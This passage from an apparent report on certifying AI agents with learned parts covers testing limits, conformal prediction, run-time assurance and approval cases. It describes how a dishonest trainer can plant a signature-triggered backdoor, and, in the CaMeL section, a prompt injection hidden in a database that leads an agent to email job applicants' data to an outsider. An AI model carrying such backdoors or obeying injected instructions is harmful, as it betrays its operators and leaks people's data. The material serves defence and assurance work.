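The 95% is also easy to misread. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, imagine 10,000 programs of which 200 are perfect. All 200 pass the tests, but so do about 5% of the 9,800 faulty ones, which is 490. A program that passes therefore has a 200 in 690 chance of being perfect, or 29%. In general, if the probability of perfection was p before the tests and every faulty program fails a share h of them, the probability afterwards is

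p / (p + (1 − h)ᵀ(1 − p)).

This formula makes the argument nearly useless for a language model. Bertolino and Strigini count a program as correct on an input only if it always handles that input correctly. Nobody seriously believes that the shop's main model always handles every possible complaint correctly, so p is practically zero and stays there however many tests the model passes.

The shop might try a narrower claim, such as that the model never proposes a refund without first looking up the customer's order. Here p could reasonably be above zero, but someone still has to supply h. For ordinary software, Voas and Miller say in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* that formal specifications, design documents and the code itself can be used to predict how readily faults will show, but none of these describes how a trained model reaches its answers.

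Another approach is to insert faults and count how many tests fail. Bertolino and Strigini think this is plausible for small procedures, where real mistakes tend to be slips in a line or two, but untrustworthy for complex software, where nobody knows what the real faults look like. The problem is worse for a neural network, because there is no reason to think that randomly changing some of its weights produces failures like those that come from gaps in the training data.

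Real systems also contain many faults that very rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fault in a language model might appear only when a customer mentions a gift voucher, a deceased relative and a change of address in one message. The shop has no reason to assume that such a fault would show up even once in a million conversations.

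### How many trials a low failure rate needs

Without a value for h, the shop can only make claims about the failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, it needs about 3/r trials without a failure, because 0.05 is roughly e⁻³. The table assumes that a person takes two minutes to grade each conversation.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Grading time |
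|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years |

These are minimum figures. If one of the conversations fails, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. If a language model does the grading and detects only 60% of bad conversations, ruling out that rate takes 50,000 approvals in a row. The count also starts again whenever the shop changes the model or the prompt. Bertolino and Strigini apply the same rule to critical software after every repair, because nobody can be sure that a repair has worked.

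The trials must also be independent, reflect how the system is actually used and look like real conversations to the model. Thirty thousand simulated customers built from 200 templates would provide much less evidence than 30,000 real ones.

Littlewood and Strigini give another way to see how little a clean record proves. Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about a system's failure rate and watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. They calculate the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing as

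t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. By the same reasoning, after 30,000 conversations without a failure, the shop should expect an even chance of at least one failure in the next 30,000.

### Very high reliability

Some systems have to be much more reliable than a refund agent. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

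In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate the reliability of a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so a test of one copy would be expected to run for over a million years before the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

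Repairing faults as they are found does not get around this. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on how six small programs had improved with each repair. One program would reach the required reliability after its 23rd repair, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini observed the same pattern in real test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less.

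Butler and Finelli allow one exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. The refund agent has a similar advantage, because the shop can run hundreds of test conversations at once. The shop is more likely to run out of realistic, correctly graded conversations than of time.

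These results are all about specified software, but they apply equally to learned components because they treat the system as a box with inputs and outputs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states in its guidance that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that takes 30,000 failure-free trials to support. Plant designers who needed more safety had to add separate protection.

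Specified software differs from learned behaviour in the evidence, besides test results, that its builders can offer. Littlewood and Strigini discuss simple designs, small changes to trusted products, proofs, and a record of success with the same methods, and find that even for software these help only modestly. For example, if a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 90% after eight successes.

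Less of this evidence is available for a language model. Its design is not simple in a way that helps a reviewer, and a new version is hard to count as a small change because it may fail on tasks the old one handled. The refund cap, by contrast, has so few possible behaviours that reading it carefully can justify more certainty than any number of tests could.

### Behaviour hidden on purpose

The faults described so far were accidental. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest supplier can do much worse. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to sell applicants a way to get any loan approved, and the bank will test the classifier before using it.

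The company can use a digital signature scheme, which is also used to prove who sent an electronic document. A secret key creates signatures, and a public key checks them. The company takes an honestly trained classifier and adds a routine that reads one part of each application as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier's answer. An ordinary application practically never contains a valid signature, so the routine leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. For a paying customer, the company uses the secret key to make tiny changes to the application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, that make the signature valid.

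A tester without the secret key cannot feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored classifier differs from the honestly trained one, because finding one would amount to forging a signature. Thirty thousand random tests would miss the backdoor, as would any practical number of carefully chosen tests.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography depends on this unproven assumption. The proof also assumes that the tester has a feasible amount of computing power and can only submit inputs and look at the answers. Someone who inspected the network itself might notice the part that checks signatures, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

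Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that remain hidden from a tester who has every learned number and all the training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. The proofs that these backdoors stay hidden cover two simple types of network with a single hidden layer, and they rest on further assumptions about hard mathematical problems. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the long training of modern networks. The backdoor also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can work out how to alter others.

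The theorems are about what a malicious trainer could do, and provide no evidence that ordinary models contain backdoors or that accidental faults are equally well hidden. An accidental fault has no secret key, so a tester has the same chance of finding it as an attacker with the same access and effort. The theorems do rule out a general method for certifying any classifier from any supplier by querying it. A dishonest programmer could also hide a signature check from tests in ordinary software, but a reviewer could find it by reading the source code.

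Many attackers have less control than this company and might only be able to slip bad examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of such examples can't get cryptographic protection for a backdoor. If training on labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the secret trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the model won't learn it either.

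Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when it was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem. The result is of limited reassurance in practice because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and the shop would have none before an attack. Kaneko also separates reconstructing the trigger from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the proof covers only reconstruction.

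This makes the supplier's identity and incentives part of the shop's evidence about a monitor. It is also a good reason to keep the refund cap in ordinary code, where a backdoor in the monitor can't change it.

### Proofs about networks

Formal verification tries to prove that a trained network has a required property for every input in a given region, rather than testing a sample of inputs. Many networks consist of units that either pass a number on or output zero. For any fixed choice of which units pass numbers on, the whole network is a linear formula that a program can check. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ such choices, so verifiers need ways to rule out huge numbers of them at once.

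In 2017, Katz and colleagues did this with a program called Reluplex for networks of exactly that size, which were designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Faster methods, which calculate limits on each unit's output, have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters. They are typically used to prove that tiny changes to one particular picture can't change the label it is given. Language models that run agents are far larger, and their inputs are long texts.

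A proof needs a property that someone can write down exactly, which may be a bigger obstacle than size. The shop can't write one down for "decides refunds properly". It could state that replacing one word with a listed synonym never changes the decision, but this would also hold for an agent that refunds everybody. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof about ordinary software may itself contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

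Verification is more promising for small learned parts. Suppose the shop replaces its language-model monitor with a small network that receives only the days since delivery (0 to 364), the refund amount (up to 200 dollars, in whole cents) and the customer's number of earlier refunds (0 to 10). A computer can try all 365 × 20,000 × 11 inputs, or about 80 million, and check, for example, that raising the refund amount never lowers the risk score. If the network always gives the same score for the same input, the result holds for every input and needs no uniformity hypothesis. However, the new monitor can't read the customer's message.

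### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction has a model give a set of possible answers, and makes the set large enough to guarantee that it contains the right one with a chosen probability. The method works for a model of any size, without looking inside it.

Suppose a shop's agent uses a model to sort complaints into four outcomes: refund, replacement, request for a photograph, or refusal. The shop takes 999 past complaints that people have labelled with the single best outcome. For each one, it records a score for that outcome, which is higher the less likely the model rated it. The shop sets the limit at the 950th lowest score. For each new complaint, the agent scores all four outcomes and keeps those at or below the limit. If only one remains, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, a person decides.

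The set has at least a 95% probability of containing the right outcome. When the new complaint's score is ranked with the old scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it falls in the first 950 95% of the time. In general, for n labelled cases and an error rate of α, the limit is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or malicious, but the sets then tend to be large and most complaints go to a person.

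The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new complaints would not change their joint probability. That assumption fails if the shop starts selling furniture, if the policy changes, or if fraudsters learn which messages get automatic approval, so a good calibration result in September does not guarantee the same performance on returns after Christmas.

The 95% is also an average over all complaints, and the shop acts automatically on only some of them. Out of 1,000 complaints, 50 sets may miss the right outcome. If 700 of the sets contain a single outcome and all 50 misses are among them, the agent gets about 7% of its automatic decisions wrong. The shop still needs a lot of data to target very low error rates. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would need at least 9,999 labelled complaints before the method could exclude any outcome.

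### Looking inside the model

Bertolino and Strigini favour another way to learn more from each test, which is to observe the program's internal state. This can reveal an error even when the final output happens to be right. They consider it safer than designing software to fail more readily when it contains a fault, as some researchers had recommended. That design makes faults easier to find, but any that remain will do more damage in use.

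Researchers can record the numbers that a neural network's units produce and look for patterns that correspond to ideas, such as that a customer is dishonest. This could reveal that a model refused a refund for a bad reason, even if the refusal was correct. But it is hard to decide what counts as an error, because nobody has specified what the millionth number inside a language model should be, whereas a programmer knows what a variable called `days_since_delivery` should contain. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that, for at least some networks, complete access is not enough to find every hidden backdoor.

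The shop usually can't see inside an outside provider's model, but it can require the model to fill in the delivery date, the policy paragraph and the type of damage before it proposes a refund. The harness can then compare the date with the order record and check that the paragraph is current. This way, the shop would count a test as an error if the model misread the date, even if it reached the right decision. Correct entries don't prove that the model's reasoning was sound, because it may not have based its decision on them.

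### When a bounded failure rate is enough

Many uses need far less reliability than an aircraft does. Littlewood and Strigini argue, for example, that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce overall risk, because human surgeons make mistakes too. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that where it can be, people who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

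They also suggest designing the software's surroundings so that it doesn't have to be extremely dependable. The shop has done this by capping each refund at 200 dollars. Suppose tests show with 95% confidence that the agent pays wrong refunds in at most 3% of cases, and it handles 10,000 cases a year. The shop should then expect at most about 300 wrong refunds a year, and at most about 60,000 dollars in losses. The 3% is a statistical estimate about a learned component, while the 200-dollar limit is guaranteed by code that anyone can check. The shop can compare these figures with the cost and error rate of human staff.

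The estimate no longer holds once a fraudster finds a message that fools the agent, because he will use it in every conversation and may share it with others. The 200-dollar cap limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds, so the shop also needs a daily limit on the agent's total refunds. With a daily limit of 2,000 dollars, the fraud costs at most that much each day until somebody notices it, however inaccurate the test results were.

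## Building a case for approval of a system with learned parts

Capping each refund and the daily total limits the shop's losses, but someone still has to decide whether the agent may start work. The owner of a small shop can decide alone, but for an aircraft part or a medical device, a regulator decides, usually from a written case that lists claims about the system, gives the evidence for each and explains why that evidence is good enough.

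### What certification adds to test results

Certification is a named body's judgement that stated evidence meets stated requirements for a stated use. In a certificate for the refund agent, the head of payments might approve version 14, with a specified main model and prompt, to issue refunds for web shop orders, up to 200 dollars each and 2,000 dollars a day, based on the evidence in an attached file.

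A test result is much narrower than an approval decision. A tester can report that 485 of 500 conversations ended well without deciding whether 97% is good enough or whether the tests covered the right things. The approver has to decide both. She can reasonably refuse an agent that passed every test if, for example, the tests used an older main model or included no complaints about furniture, which the shop is about to start selling. *AgentAssay* calls its passing verdict a certificate, but under this definition the verdict is only evidence that an approver might use.

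Four kinds of argument about a learned part are open to an approver, and most real cases need more than one.

| Argument | What the approver needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The use is limited and the measured failure rate is acceptable | A defined range of inputs, a maximum rate that reflects the harm, and test cases drawn independently from that range | Inputs change, and fraudsters choose theirs |
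| A specified checker and a safe fallback enclose the learned part | A property that code can check before an action takes effect | Many important properties have no such check |
| The system is safe enough if the learned part meets an assumption | A model of the rest of the system, and evidence for the assumption | The assumption may fail in live use |
| The developer used good data and a sound process | The developer's records | Records don't give a failure rate |

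### Limiting the use

The shop's estimate that at most 3% of refunds are wrong belongs to the first kind of argument. It holds only for the messages that the test sample represents, so the approval has to specify those messages, and the harness has to keep all others away from the agent. Messages about furniture are easy to exclude because the order record shows what the customer bought. But nobody can reliably recognise a fraudulent message in advance, so the approver can't exclude fraud by declaring it outside the permitted use.

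The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants where the boundaries of the intended use lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases as well as normal ones. It wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

### Enclosing the learned part

An approver who can't accept a measured failure rate can ask for a design in which the critical claim doesn't depend on the learned part. The best-known example is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It pairs a high-performing subsystem that is too complex to verify with a simpler, less capable one that does the same job and has been verified. A small piece of decision code monitors the complex subsystem and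 switches to the simple one when necessary. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, says the resulting system has the safety of the simple algorithm and the features of the complex one.

Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer can verify a slow sorting method but not a fast one. The system runs the fast method and then checks that no item is smaller than the one before it, which takes a single pass through the list. If the check fails, the slow method sorts the list instead. A faulty fast method could pass this check by returning a list of zeros, so the system lets it swap items but not change them.

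The article also compared this design with building several diverse versions of a program. According to Foo's slides of the same name, dividing resources among diverse versions can raise or lower reliability, and a simple, reliable core matters more than how diverse the versions are. That fits the N-version experiments, in which separately written programs had some of the same mistakes.

Aviation has standardized a similar arrangement. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes run-time assurance, which checks a function while it operates, as an alternative to design-time assurance. It covers complex functions, as well as commercial products not developed to aerospace standards. These can include learned components. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a presentation on an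 earlier edition of the standard, says that the learned component "may still contain surprises" but that the architecture keeps them from affecting safety.

This moves the burden of proof to smaller parts but doesn't remove it. Under ASTM's practice, the parts that provide run-time assurance must meet the level of design assurance that a safety assessment requires. The designer must also work out where the safe boundary lies, and the switch must act before the aircraft reaches it. For example, a drone that must not cross a fence might fly at 20 m/s, brake at 5 m/s², and check its position ten times a second. It needs v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop and may fly another 2 metres before the next check, so the fallback must take over at least 42 metres from the fence.

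The refund agent has no equivalent of this braking distance, because the shop may never recover a payment once it goes out. The harness therefore has to check every refund before payment, and the fallback is to pass the case to a person. This works well for the 200-dollar cap but not for the refund policy, because ordinary code can't decide whether a customer dropped his blender. The shop can use its learned monitor as the checker instead, but the claim then depends on the monitor's measured miss rate, so the approver must again accept a failure rate.

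### CaMeL, an enclosure for agents

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) protects an agent from prompt injection by enclosing a language model in ordinary code. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a three o'clock meeting.

1. A privileged model receives the request and writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message. It never receives the contents of the channel.
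2. A quarantined model receives the channel's messages and extracts the address. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the relevant security policies, which are functions that allow or deny the call based on its arguments and their labels.

If an attacker has written "forward everything to me" in the channel, the quarantined model may return the wrong address, but nothing in the channel can add a step to the program. A policy can also block messages to an address that came from an untrusted source. These guarantees depend on the interpreter and the policies, not on how well the models resist malicious instructions.

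CaMeL's guarantees don't establish that the agent as a whole is secure. An attacker can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs and, without a suitable policy, can change the values passed to a permitted call. CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that the privileged model's program does what the user wanted.

CaMeL's protection can make agents less successful at their tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Putting CaMeL on every agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models,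 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's reply before anyone has seen the reply. The researchers had to add descriptions of each tool's output to get reasonable results.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo to systems with several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, but results varied widely between models. The success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL makes that model safer.

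All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, each agent was running CaMeL properly. A coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, had them summarised, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. Someone had hidden an instruction in the database. The notification agent treated the coordinator's whole message, including the summary, as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

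The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents loses the guarantee if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their repair sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against the repaired system, but task success fell by another 3.2 points on average. With zero successes in 949 attacks on each model, the 95% interval for the attack success rate extends to 0.4%, and the attacks weren't adapted to the defence. The argument about the interpreter is therefore stronger evidence for the repair, and an approver can check it by reading the interpreter's code.

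CaMeL's policies are also poorly suited to requirements about a whole run, because each policy examines one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns the privileged model's program into a finite-state machine. Before any tool runs, a model checker tests every possible path through that machine against such rules. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path and tries to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

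The shop would have to adapt CaMeL before using it, because CaMeL trusts the user's request and the refund agent's user is a customer, who may be a fraudster. The shop would need to write the trusted request itself and treat the customer's message as untrusted data. Then no message could add a payment to the program. But a customer could still lie about how his kettle broke, and the program would run as intended on the false information.

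### Deriving a system guarantee from an assumption

In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer shows that the rest of a system has a property G whenever one part satisfies an assumption A. If someone else shows that the part satisfies A, the whole system has G. Both steps can be proofs for ordinary code, but for a learned part, A is usually a claim about its error rate, which someone has to measure.

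Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway, in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. Nobody could write an exact model of the camera and the network, so the researchers replaced both with a table that gives, for each true position, the probability that the network reports each possible position. They estimated these probabilities from 11,108 test samples, without looking inside the network.

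Combining the table with the controller and the aircraft's motion gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A program can then calculate, for instance, how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway.

The same method works for refunds (all figures here are illustrative). Suppose a model judges whether the customer broke the item, and fixed rules pay the refund if it answers no. On 400 test complaints where the customer did break the item, the model gets 20 wrong, an error rate e of 5%. A customer whom the agent refuses writes again with probability r = 0.5, and the model judges the new message afresh. The probability g that such a customer eventually gets a refund is then

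g = e + (1 − e) × r × g

and solving for g gives

g = e / (1 − r(1 − e)).

Here g is 0.05/0.525, or about 9.5%, nearly double the error rate in the component's own test.

The formula can also set a requirement for the model. If the shop can tolerate a g of at most 10%, then e must be no more than about 5.3%. The test result of 5% is below that limit, but its 95% interval runs from 3.3% to 7.6%, which corresponds to a g of about 6% to 14%, so the approver should ask for more test cases.

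The calculation also assumes that the model makes mistakes equally often on first and second messages, but it may make more on the second if the customer changes his story after a refusal. Using an average error rate is also a problem. The earlier taxiing work used one table for all conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) treats this as an important limitation and builds a separate table for each environment condition. The shop could likewise measure e separately for complaints with and without photographs.

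### Evidence about data and training

Aviation authorities have traditionally relied on tracing each line of code back to a requirement, but EASA acknowledges that this is difficult for systems that learn from data. It argues that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process", so authorities should also ask how developers selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and whether the data represent the intended use. MLEAP, a research project that EASA cites, studied how to assess how complete data are and how well models generalise.

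Records like these can reveal faults that tests miss. If the shop trained its monitor only on complaints from the summer, or if some test cases were also in the training data, a high test score may be poor evidence that the monitor works. But even good records can't show that a model learned the right rule from good data. ECSS's *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024), written for the European space sector, therefore gives guidance on selecting and validating data but also places the trained model inside a "safety cage".

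The argument from process also requires access to training records. The shop has these for its own monitor, but the provider of its main model is unlikely to hand over its data, so the argument is most useful for small models that the applicant trained itself.

### What regulators and standards bodies have published

Much of the official guidance is still in draft. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. In June 2026, it proposed a third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human intervention, and took comments until 12 August. EASA intends a formal proposal from November 2025 for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI to support the use of AI in the aviation domains identified in the EU's AI Act, and later in others. EASA's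 September 2026 paper includes large language models only as one of several emerging technologies for discussion, so a supplier who wanted to put one in a cockpit would have little settled guidance to follow.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked together on AI since 2019. Their guideline on developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, is also a draft. Their committee's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026, with a supplement on reinforcement learning planned for mid-2027.

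Outside aviation, ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes methods for using AI inside a safety function and for protecting AI-controlled equipment with ordinary safety functions, as the Simplex architecture does. Requirements will come in a later specification, TS 22440. DIN, the German standards institute, lists the requirements part as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence*, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of the examples part in April 2026. ISO/IEC's draft TS 42119-3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and presents them as supplementing conventional tests rather than replacing them.

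### Approving changes in advance

An approval applies to one version of a system, but developers retrain learned parts and providers retire them. Requiring a new approval for every change would be slow and discourage improvements, but allowing any change without one would make the original approval meaningless.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or changes the system's intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change may take on the provider's obligations, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the newsletter datalawgy. A bank that bought an agent for approving personal loans and replaced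 its main model could therefore become legally responsible as the provider. The shop's refund agent is probably not a high-risk system.

It is not yet clear how often a new main model counts as a substantial modification. The official guidelines on this question are still being prepared, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the start date of the duties for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

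The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed approach for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and then make the planned changes without a new submission for each. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. Under the guidance, the method should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

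The plan has to be specific. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that it should contain a limited number of modifications, so a manufacturer can't ask for general permission to improve the device. Changes must also stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive. The agency has already authorised devices with such plans.

This kind of plan suits a manufacturer that retrains its own model on new scans better than one that rents a language model. A manufacturer that rents its model can specify how it will test a new version, but it can't describe how the provider will collect data or train the model. It also can't plan for unannounced updates, so the plan requires a fixed model version.

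The shop can still borrow the format. Its approver might agree in advance that the team can install a newer version of the same provider's model if every contract test passes, the success rate on 500 paired tasks falls by no more than two percentage points, and wrong refunds do not increase by more than a stated amount. The team would have to keep the old version ready and record each change. A new tool, a higher cap or a new product range would be outside the plan and need a new decision.

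### The refund agent's case

The shop can now sort its claims by the evidence behind them. An approver can accept some claims outright and others only as measured rates, and should strike the rest from the case.

| Claim | Decision | Evidence | After a change of main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single payment exceeds 200 dollars | Approve | Reading the code; scripted tests on every route to a payment | Stands if the harness is unchanged |
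| Refunds total at most 2,000 dollars a day | Approve | As above, including simultaneous refunds | Stands if the harness is unchanged |
| The agent follows the policy in at least 97 of 100 ordinary conversations | Accept as a measured rate | Graded conversations drawn from live use | Void |
| The monitor flags at least 90% of the agent's wrong refunds | Accept as a measured rate | The agent's own errors, labelled by people | Void |
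| No message can talk the agent into a wrong refund | Strike out | None | Still unsupported |
| The agent treats every customer fairly | Strike out until the shop defines "fairly" | None | Still unsupported |

The wording of the first claim matters because a harness that pays two 150-dollar refunds on the same order satisfies "no single payment exceeds 200 dollars" but not "no customer receives more than 200 dollars." The claim also depends on only one small service holding the payment key. If a programmer later gives the key to a nightly job, the approval no longer covers the running system, even though the cap and the model are unchanged.

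Suppose the shop then replaces the main model. The code that enforces the cap is the same, so the evidence from reading it still applies. But the new model may write its tool calls in a different format, so a programmer may have to change the parser. If the parser changes, the harness is no longer the one the approver examined, so the shop has to rerun the scripted tests, which takes minutes.

Replacing the main model invalidates the measured rate of following the policy, because that rate described the old model. It also invalidates the monitor's detection rate, since the new model will make different mistakes. If a language model graded the test conversations, people have to check its grading again. The retriever's results remain valid if the harness searches with the customer's own words, but not if the main model writes the search query.

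Collecting and grading a few hundred new conversations takes time, and until that's done the approver has no measured rate for the new model. She can still allow a small trial, because the limits in the harness don't depend on that rate. If she lowers the daily limit to 200 dollars, two weeks of live refunds can cost the shop at most 2,800 dollars, even if the new model gets every one wrong.
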